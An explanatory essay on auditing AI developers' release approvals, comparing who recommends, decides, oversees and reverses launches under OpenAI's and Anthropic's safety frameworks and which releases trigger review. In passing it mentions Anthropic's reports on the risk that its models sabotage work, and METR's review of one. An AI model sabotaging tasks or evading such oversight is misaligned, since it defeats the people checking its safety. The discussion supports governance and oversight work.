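# Auditing release approvals and sign-off records at AI developers

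## What a release approval is and what an audit of it asks

A release approval is an AI developer's formal decision on whether to give people access to a new model, or a significant new feature, that they did not have before. A release can be to the public, a partner's users or the developer's own staff. Much of what a developer promises about this decision is in its safety framework, which is its own policy on the tests, safeguards and decisions that dangerous capabilities require. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that twelve companies had published a framework as of May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

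Outsiders can read the framework and see that the model was released, but they can see very little of what happened in between. In an audit of release approvals, someone independent investigates this by comparing the company's records of a decision with the rules it had for making that decision.

### From trained model to release

Release processes differ in their details but usually follow roughly the same order. When training is finished or nearly finished, staff run capability tests, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. If the results cross a threshold in the developer's safety framework, the framework calls for safeguards, and further tests measure whether those safeguards work, for example whether a filter still blocks harmful answers when testers try to trick it. Staff write up the results in a report, and a group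 of reviewers reads it and recommends what to do. Someone with the authority to decide then approves or rejects the release. Around launch, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks.

During the release process, various people give sign-offs, which are recorded agreements to single steps. A head of security, for example, may sign off on the protection of the model's files without having any say over whether the model is released. A collection of sign-offs is therefore not an approval, though it is easily mistaken for one.

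Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group recommends, the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that testing led the company to conclude that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. That put Astra over the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so stronger safeguards became a requirement.

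A model usually needs more than one approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which the model runs in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company get access. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An auditor who starts from the public launch will therefore miss the release to staff. This is a serious omission because a model that no outsider uses can still do harm, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

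The system card does not fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Even a fully candid account of the tests would not establish who had read the results by the time the company approved the release.

### What makes a check an audit

People in AI use the word "audit" broadly, including for tests of a model's behaviour. In the older, narrower sense, which Schuett (2024) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, an auditor evaluates whether something complies with criteria set beforehand. His example is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm compares a company's financial statement with a recognised accounting standard. The auditor needs criteria and evidence, and must not audit his or her own work.

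The criteria for a release approval come primarily from the developer's safety framework and internal procedures, but they can also come from law. OpenAI (2026) has a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Developers change their release criteria. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. An auditor has to judge each release against the version in force on the day of the decision, because using a later version could fault releases that followed the rules at the time or clear releases that broke them.

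Some criteria are also much easier to audit than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a fairly good one from Google's framework. When a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, external deployments and large-scale internal ones may take place only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. An auditor can check whether the judgement came before the deployment, but would have to learn from internal papers which body is the appropriate one and how large "large-scale" is.

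In a November blog post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group. No release can break a rule that only permits review, though the company's internal procedure may well be firmer than the post. Homewood and colleagues criticize a similar clause in Anthropic's framework, under which the company "may" ask outside experts for their views. They would prefer a condition that triggers the consultation.

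Where the wording is loose, they suggest that the company translate each commitment into controls, which are small checks that a reviewer can answer with yes or no. Their mock example starts from the aim of keeping a safety case accurate after deployment. The reviewer checks whether the company has designated two team members to monitor the safety case and whether a check-in meeting takes place after each release. These answers are more useful than a general impression of diligence, but translating commitments into controls costs money, and overly rigid controls can slow a company's response to a new risk.

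Evidence comes in several grades. Homewood and colleagues sort it by how close it lies to the work:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What an auditor can learn about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who was supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Approval emails, request tickets, internal reports | Whether the steps left a trace, and in what order |
| Operational | Staff interviews, watching a process from start to finish | Whether people work the way the documents describe |
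| Technical | Test results, system logs | Whether the facts in the report were right |

The last column applies their scheme to release approvals. An audit of a decision may need the technical evidence more than one would expect. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a cryptographic comparison between the version of the model that was safety-tested and the version in use. If the two differ, the approval was for a different model from the one in use.

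Auditing a release decision is different from testing the model. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards have tested models before launch and found problems that the developers then fixed. These tests are valuable, but they don't show whether the person who approved the release had the authority to do so or had seen the results. Gomez and colleagues assign those questions to what they call governance-level audits, which they distinguish from audits of the model itself and of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Governance-level audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest because decision rights change less often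 than models do, but they cannot establish on their own that a safeguard works.

### Design, operation and the decision itself

Suppose a safety framework requires a biology test before any public launch. An auditor can ask three questions about it, and the answers may differ.

Auditors use "design effectiveness" to mean whether a process would work if people followed it. A framework that requires a test but lets the launch team waive it without anyone else's approval is poorly designed, even if everyone follows it.

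Did people follow it? This is operating effectiveness. If the test report carries a date three days after the launch, they did not.

An auditor may ask whether the decision to release a model was a good one. Suppose the test ran on time and the right committee approved the release, but the testers gave the model only easy questions and nobody on the committee asked about that. The paperwork would be in order even though the developer was selling a dangerous model.

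Gomez and colleagues describe examining design and operation as the core of an auditor's fieldwork, and they give a case from outside AI where the two differed. Before its 2017 data breach, the American credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies that would have reassured anyone who read only those documents. Investigators found that the company had nevertheless left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

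The same caution applies to outside grades of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Google's framework 12% for risk culture, based on what the published document contains. This is a judgement of the framework's design, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

Homewood and colleagues make a similar distinction in slightly different terms, between compliance and adequacy reviews. A compliance review examines whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks that the company's systems pose. Compliance is close to operating effectiveness, while adequacy covers the design and, for a single release, the soundness of the decision.

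A release can comply with the developer's framework and still be inadequate. The framework may set a low bar, be so vague that a wide range of conduct meets it, or omit the danger that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that existing frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A developer could satisfy every line of such a framework and release an image generator that does great harm. The frameworks also typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Where the rule is that someone must judge the safeguards sufficient, a compliance reviewer can confirm that someone did, but determining whether the judgement was right is a separate and harder task.

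The people involved also have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate, because a pause is extremely expensive for a developer. Schuett warns that they may drift into ticking boxes, and a compliance review that only ticks boxes will not detect this.

A team may also skip a required review and launch a model that turns out to be harmless. An auditor should still report this as a compliance failure, because the next skipped review might be one that would have found a problem. To be fair to the decision-makers, an auditor should judge their decision by what they knew, or would have known had they done the required work, rather than by whether harm followed.

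### Internal and outside auditors

Two kinds of auditor could do this work. An internal audit team belongs to the company but is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. Schuett places it in the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. The people who build and ship the product form the first line and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. Specialists who support, monitor and challenge them form the second. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in the operations it examines. A safety committee that recommends for or against releases would belong to the second line. It cannot also audit the approvals, because the audit covers its own recommendations.

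Schuett argues for internal audit largely because a board's non-executive members work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may say what they think the board wants to hear. If a chief risk officer reports that risk is under control, the head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out that its method is flawed. Schuett adds that an internal team could find ineffective practices that would otherwise go unnoticed and give worried employees somewhere to raise concerns. This argument seems right, if incomplete, for release approvals, because a board that relies on management's summaries to oversee launches cannot independently tell whether a review was late or missing.

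His evidence, however, comes from other industries, because he could find no public information showing that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. He acknowledges that auditors slow work down and may delay a release by weeks or months, though he thinks such a delay can be in the company's own interest. He also notes that senior managers find informal ways to influence a formally independent team, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

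An outside reviewer is harder for management to capture, but the company usually pays for the review, and a firm that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be generous. Expertise is also a problem. According to Homewood and colleagues, the big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but have little background in frontier AI, while specialist evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI but have little background in compliance reviews. Their more ambitious option is to hire one of each. They prefer to call these voluntary checks "reviews" because "audit" tends to suggest a more formal procedure and a higher level of assurance. A company's announcement that a third party has reviewed its framework therefore may not imply the assurance people expect from an audit.

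An auditor's access to evidence may matter more than who employs them. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material in-house, but the specialists may then see less. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence.

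Little such auditing has been done so far. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks covered developers' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. Two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described outside assessments of compliance as limited and attributed this to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

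### What an auditor asks of a release

Whoever does the work, the questions about a particular release are much the same.

- Who had the authority to approve it, and did that person or body actually do so?
- Was it a covered release, meaning one that policy or law required to go through review? If the developer treated it as exempt, on what grounds?
- What was the residual risk, the risk that remained with the safeguards in place, and did someone entitled to accept it do so formally?
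- What evidence did the decision-makers have in front of them, and did anyone write down the conditions they set and the objections they heard?
- Did every required review finish before the launch, or did the release go ahead without one?
- If the reviewers advised against the release, who overruled them, and with what right?
- Have reviews at this developer ever stopped, delayed or restricted a release?
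- Will a named executive certify that the answers are true, and what happens to that person if they are not?
- How many of these answers could the auditor check first-hand, and how many rest on the company's word?

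## Who has the authority to approve a release

Several people with different powers usually take part in a release decision. Someone with the power to recommend tells the decision-maker what to decide and why. Someone with the power to decide grants or refuses the release approval. An overseer may see the decision and its supporting documents, ask questions and demand reports, but cannot change the outcome. Someone with the power to reverse can cancel or replace a decision that another person has made.

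Company announcements can leave a committee's powers unclear. If a company says that a committee "reviews" every launch, the committee might give advice, have to agree before anything launches, read a summary each quarter, or be able to order a withdrawal. An auditor has to find out which, because launching without the committee's agreement breaks a rule only if that agreement was required.

Someone with a veto can stop a release but cannot approve it alone. That person shares the power to decide, because the release needs at least two people to agree. A veto works before launch, whereas a reversal may come afterwards, which is too late for some releases. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people have copies that the board cannot recall.

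### Who holds the powers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) are specific enough to compare. The table also includes a row for who can change the rules.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts who draft a risk report, and the people who comment on it |
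| Decide | The CEO, or a person the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in one special case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too |
| Oversee | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Reverse | The board | Nobody named in the policy |
| Change the rules | The CEO or delegate, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

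At OpenAI, the person who decides on releases also decides on the rules for releases, though the board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic's two approvers cannot relax their own rules without the board. This is a better design, but it has not made the rules hard to change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by early July, although some of those revisions added oversight.

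The "appropriate governance function" in Google's framework could be one executive or a board. An auditor at Meta, Microsoft or xAI would have to fill in the same rows from that company's framework and internal documents, and should not assume the answers resemble OpenAI's or Anthropic's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the elements the policies share, but says each policy takes a distinct approach.

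### OpenAI's chain of decision

The process in version 2 of OpenAI's framework begins with automated tests of each model the framework covers. Staff compare the results with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. They then submit a Capabilities Report, containing the results and anything that affects how to interpret them, to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

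The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented route to such harm. The test scores inform this judgement but do not determine it. If the scores are below the chosen levels, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside specialists.

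For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how severe harm could come about from the planned deployment, which safeguards address each route, how well they work, what risk remains, and any notable limits of the information. The group reads it alongside the Capabilities Report and also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. It then has three options:

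1. It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for further evaluation of whether the safeguards work.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend different conditions for the deployment or stronger safeguards.

The list does not include a flat recommendation against release. OpenAI's announcement of version 2 gives the same range, from approving deployment to requesting more evaluation or stronger protections, and under the framework the group should keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as it can. An auditor who looks for a memo advising against the launch may therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that the reviewers were satisfied. An unmet condition, or a request for testing that nobody carried out, can amount to advice against launching. A CEO who knew of it and launched anyway overrode the reviewers,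 but if nobody with authority considered it, the process failed before the decision.

All the group's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership makes the final decision on whether to deploy. It also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. If a member displeases the CEO, leadership can therefore let their term expire instead of dismissing them.

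Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says this is because the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging out the discussion. The clause could mean only that the CEO need not wait for a group that stalls, or it could mean that he may leave the group out whenever he likes. The wording fits the broader reading better, but elsewhere the framework has the group review the reports for every deployment in scope. An auditor would want to know which reading the company uses internally and how often leadership has relied on the clause.

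A similar difficulty arises when the group has taken part and found the safeguards insufficient, but the CEO approves the release anyway. The framework requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but it also gives leadership the final decision. An auditor could reasonably find either that the CEO replaced the group's judgement with his own, as the framework allows, or that he released a model that the framework forbids. The internal procedure ought to state what a CEO who disagrees with the group must do, such as record why he thinks the safeguards are sufficient.

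The board comes last, and its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. Version 2 lets the board, rather than the committee, reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee's charter might give it more power, such as the ability to hold back a launch, so an auditor should read the charter before concluding that the committee has no power to intervene.

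The auditor also needs to establish which board this is. Version 2 refers to the OpenAI board of directors, while OpenAI's November 2026 post places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If the company that ships the model has a separate board, the auditor needs to know which board can overturn the CEO's decision.

### From the 2023 beta to the unfinished rewrite

Much of this chain is older than version 2 of the framework. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, shortly after a leadership crisis. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hierarchy with the board at the top and an advisory group whose members the CEO appointed for year-long terms. The CEO's control over the group's membership therefore dates from the first version.

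The work done for the group has changed more. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a dedicated Preparedness team did the technical work and regularly sent the group reports with recommendations. Version 2 made the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report the main documents for a decision, but it does not name the team that must write them. This omission has mattered more since the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, and that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, an auditor of a release from that period should establish who wrote the two reports and whom they answered to, because an advisory group can only be as independent as the information it receives.

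OpenAI's newer documents don't obviously change who can approve a release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with legal duties and overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI presents the two together as a description of its practices. They can cover different models because only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. When OpenAI published the newer framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. An auditor would start with the Preparedness Framework and then check whether the newer one assigns any step to someone else.

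OpenAI is revising the framework behind these approvals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which dates mostly from 2023. In Version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it placed Astra at that level on 1 September under the existing version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

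Meanwhile, OpenAI has been adding decisions that come before a release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise these practices. Until it finishes, an auditor should ask who may approve the documentation for a training run, rather than assume it is the person who approves launches.

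### Anthropic's two approvers

Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They base it on a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of the company's models and the measures against them, and records whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually also seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The draft and comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approval, they must promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

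The Trust is an independent body, designed so that its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the company's board within four years. The Trust's most important influence over releases may therefore be its choice of directors. It has also gained some direct powers. An April revision of the policy let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and required the company to brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These are strong oversight powers, but they do not allow the Trust to stop a launch.

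Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months but may release a model at any time. A signature on the latest report is therefore weak evidence that anyone approved a particular model, unless the report covered the plan to release it. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed before, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy does not require the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve that analysis in the same way. Between reports, the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions applies. An auditor should ask for the officer's approval of the release in question and for the company's working definition of "relevant".

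The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the two approvers. Each has a veto if both must agree, but the officer is only an adviser if the CEO's view prevails. The policy doesn't specify who appoints or removes the officer either. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder. A co-founder may find it easier than a junior employee to refuse the CEO, but as chief science officer Kaplan is also judging the products of his own research organisation.

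Approval by two people is not enough when "marginal risk" plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that its models add little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report, while an argument that plays a smaller part requires only extra disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the February version as requiring this approval when the decision rests partly on marginal risk. The policy gives judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two people whose decision might need the board's approval can rule that it doesn't.

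Overrides are also harder to detect at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's advisory group issues a recommendation that an auditor can compare with the decision. Anthropic's policy is to ask colleagues for criticism, but it does not require them, individually or as a group, to recommend for or against a release. An auditor could read extensive criticism and still not know whether the CEO and the officer went against advice.

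### A delegate who also owns the launch date

Suppose OpenAI's CEO designates the head of a product division to decide whether to release the company's next model. The division head has promised the model to customers by the end of the quarter. The Safety Advisory Group asks for two more weeks of safeguard tests, but she approves the release without the extra tests.

The delegate had the authority to approve the release by herself. Version 2 sets no conditions on whom the CEO may designate, so the delegate can be someone whose bonus depends on the launch. The document is much stricter about computer systems. For models at the High level, access to systems must follow separation of duties, which means that no one person controls every step, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.

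Letting the division head decide has some merit, because she knows the product and, under the Three Lines Model, her division is ultimately responsible for its risks anyway. The CEO also has a commercial interest in the launch, so barring delegates who have launch targets would not make the decision disinterested. But the CEO answers to the board for everything the company does, including a disaster two years later, while a division head may have to answer mainly for meeting the launch date.

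The auditor should report that the approval was valid but the control was badly designed. A simple improvement would be a written delegation that returns the decision to the CEO whenever the advisory group has not recommended release. Anthropic's requirement for two approvers also offers some protection if the second approver has no launch target, but the policy does not require this.

### A board that learns of a release afterwards

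A company may break no written rule if its directors first learn of a release from a summary two weeks after the launch, though many people would call this a failure of governance. OpenAI promises its board committee visibility but doesn't say when. Anthropic's policy deliberately places notice to the board after the executives' approval, and it says "promptly" without specifying a number of days.

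The auditor should record when the executives approved the release, when the board received notice, and when people got access to the model. If the board received notice a day after approval but ten days before launch, the directors had a real opportunity to intervene. Their silence is then informative, although an overseer's silence is never an approval. If notice came after the launch, the board could only order a withdrawal, after customers had begun to depend on the product.

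Outside advice can come late too. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report for full external review, the reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The model may be in wide use by then. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust conduct their own, and that it may later require this.

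Telling the board afterwards is defensible because companies release models and updates often. If part-time directors had to approve every release, they would soon approve most of them unread, and their approval would shield executives from blame for decisions the directors had not examined. It makes more sense to give the board advance notice only where it is most likely to be useful, which is when a release goes against the reviewers' recommendation or involves a model at the highest danger level.

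Anthropic's policy requires the board's consent when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. If the board learned of such a decision only after the launch, the release was not validly approved under the policy. The auditor therefore has to determine whether consent was required before judging whether notice was late.

### One accountable decider or a reviewer's veto

OpenAI's design rests on the idea that one person should decide and take the blame. With a committee, every member can later claim to have had doubts. A single decider can also act quickly, including to stop something. Version 2 has a fast track for a severe risk that develops suddenly, under which the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. A body that needed unanimity might take too long to agree. Another argument is that a release decision extends beyond the Safety Advisory Group's competence.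 The group assesses a few kinds of severe harm, and a release decision has to weigh these against the model's benefits and against harms outside the group's remit.

Defenders of a reviewer veto argue that wrongly releasing a model can do far more harm than wrongly holding one back. A mistaken delay loses the company some weeks of revenue and makes users wait, while a mistaken release may help someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. The CEO feels the losses from a delay directly but shares the harm from a disaster with everyone else, so a veto gives some weight to the people outside the company who would suffer that harm. A veto also changes the discussion before the decision, because a product team has more reason to answer the reviewers' questions if it needs their agreement and not only the CEO's.

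A CEO is badly placed to judge impartially whether a rival's progress makes a launch necessary. Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve decisions of this kind, which suggests that the company sees the problem. This judgement matters because a common objection to a veto is that one company's restraint achieves little. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its policy, saying that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The argument has some force against any rigid rule, including a veto, but it depends on a judgement about competitors.

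However, a veto is a weak check if the CEO chooses who holds it. If OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group a veto and changed nothing else, leadership would still appoint the members each year and name the chair, and it would have a much stronger reason to choose agreeable people. The group might also become less candid, since reviewers may find it easier to write an unwelcome opinion when that opinion alone cannot stop a launch.

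For these reasons, a limited veto seems better than a full veto or none. An objection from the reviewers would suspend the release until a board committee had read it and heard from the CEO, and the committee would then decide within a fixed number of days. The CEO would still decide ordinary cases, reviewers could not block a launch indefinitely, and the board would learn of a serious disagreement while it could still act. This would slow some releases when people who know the subject think the company is moving too fast. It would also require directors who understand the objections, and boards vary in that respect.

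An auditor can check whether a company followed the design it adopted without resolving this debate. But an auditor who has also agreed to assess the design should say plainly when a company describes its reviewers as a safeguard without giving them any way to stop a release.

### Papers that prove authority

A published framework shows which office holds a power. It rarely shows who held the office on a given day, or whether the CEO had passed the power to somebody else. For that an auditor needs internal papers:

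- **Charters** of the board, its safety committee and any advisory group, which set out each body's powers, its membership and how many members must be present for a valid decision.
- **Appointment letters** for the members and chair of the advisory group or for the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the dates on which each term began and ended.
- **Delegations**, in which the CEO names the person who may decide, the releases this covers, any limits, and whether the delegate may pass the power on.
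- **Board resolutions and minutes**, where the board had to consent or where it reversed a decision.

The date of an approval matters as much as the signature, because the authority to approve can expire. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, so someone who sat on it in March may have had no seat in May. Authority delegated for one model does not cover its successor. A release that involves a partner may also need the consent of that company or of a shared body, such as the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up.

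Companies sometimes fix a missing approval by having someone with the authority approve the decision afterward. Lawyers call this ratification, and it may settle whether the company is bound by what its employee did. It does not change the fact that nobody with the authority to approve the release had done so by the day of the launch. The auditor should report this even if the CEO signs the next morning and would have signed the day before.

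Even when the paperwork is in order, someone other than the named approver may be making the decisions. If the CEO has approved every launch within minutes of the product chief's request, the product chief is probably the one deciding. Auditors can detect this from interviews and the times on approval emails, but not from a charter. If a company cannot produce a delegation or appointment letter, the auditor should record the authority as unproven. A senior job title is not enough evidence, because many senior people at a developer want the model to launch and only one or two of them have the right to approve it.

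## Which releases need approval

An auditor first has to establish whether a developer's approval policy covered a release, because a release cannot breach a policy that does not cover it. Suppose a developer requires a biology test before the launch of any "major" model, and a product manager enters the next model on the launch form as minor. The model can then go out untested without anyone breaking a rule. Even if the policy reserves approvals for the CEO, the product manager has decided whether the review takes place.

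Classifying a release as exempt is also harder to notice than overruling the reviewers. When a CEO launches against advice, an auditor can compare the advice with the decision. An exempt release never reaches the reviewers, so the auditor has no recommendation to compare.

### What triggers a review

The main rules start from different events and lead to different duties:

| Rule | What triggers it | What must then happen |
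|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment that might reach a danger threshold not already dealt with | Tests, a report to the Safety Advisory Group and a recommendation |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Public deployment of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | A published risk analysis |
| Google's safety framework | External or large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached a critical capability level | A judgement that the safety case is adequate |
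| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | A public report, before or at deployment |

OpenAI's general test has two parts. The Preparedness Framework covers a deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally;
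- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only employees use;
- a significant change in the conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

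A change in the conditions of use can require review even if the model stays the same. Customers may fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor what people do with them. Under the framework, testers should take the planned access into account, for example by fine-tuning the model themselves if the company will publish the weights. If they did no fine-tuning, an auditor should question whether their report supports releasing the weights.

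Unexpected gains are harder to handle because nobody can notice one without testing for it. The framework says in a footnote that distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. A team that skips the tests because it expects no gain will have no such reason. Quick automated tests of every derived model would solve much of this problem. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

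Anthropic compares new models with old ones, so an auditor should check which old model the staff used. If staff compare each release only with the one before, five small improvements can escape review even though they add up to a large one. Anthropic's rule avoids this by using models it has already analysed as the baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Its Risk Reports can help catch releases that were wrongly classified because they come out on a regular schedule regardless of how a model is classified, though the next one may come months after a launch.

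Google's requirement for a safety case applies only if a test shows that the model's capabilities have reached a critical level. An auditor should therefore examine the test even when Google concludes that the model fell short of that level.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A developer cannot avoid the definition by calling its model experimental, although outsiders may have to trust the developer's count of operations. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so skipping a review that the framework requires may break the law, even though the law itself does not require anyone to approve a release.

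A computing threshold can miss a dangerous model that is small and efficiently trained, though OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still cover it. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the legal thresholds but concerns less extreme harm, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An auditor therefore needs to check a release against both documents.

### Who settles the doubtful cases

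When it is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination", although it can otherwise only make recommendations. But the group can decide a case only if someone brings it. A product team that considers its model plainly exempt has no reason to ask, and the framework does not say who decides that a case is ambiguous. OpenAI could close this gap by regularly sending the group a list of every exemption, including those the product teams thought obvious.

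More concrete triggers would also leave fewer doubtful cases. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, calls for light testing each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The template also calls for this testing after each phase of later training, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations. An employee can tell whether a new team has access far more easily than whether a change is "significant".

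So many triggers might overwhelm the reviewers, as OpenAI was already releasing improved models more often than ever when it wrote version 2. METR's template limits the workload by requiring the full assessment only for market launches, material changes and, with some exceptions, six-monthly checks of the most capable models. This seems sensible, provided the light tests can detect the changes that matter.

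### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched its GPT-4.1 models on 14 April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said OpenAI did not plan to publish one because it did not regard GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

The explanation accounts for the missing document but doesn't establish whether anyone reviewed the model internally. Publication and internal review are separate duties under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which promises public information for "major deployments" and internal reports for every covered deployment. A release can therefore need a review but no system card. A published system card also doesn't show that the review was finished before launch, because a company can publish the card on launch day and complete the review a week later.

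Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on which model it is compared with. OpenAI advertised large gains over its older GPT-4o, reporting, for example, that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time. But OpenAI had already released o1, which version 2 lists as a frontier model. If o1 was at least as capable in biology and cybersecurity, exempting GPT-4.1 was reasonable, because the new model would have added little danger. Version 2 gives examples of frontier models but no definition, so an auditor would want both models' results on the same tests.

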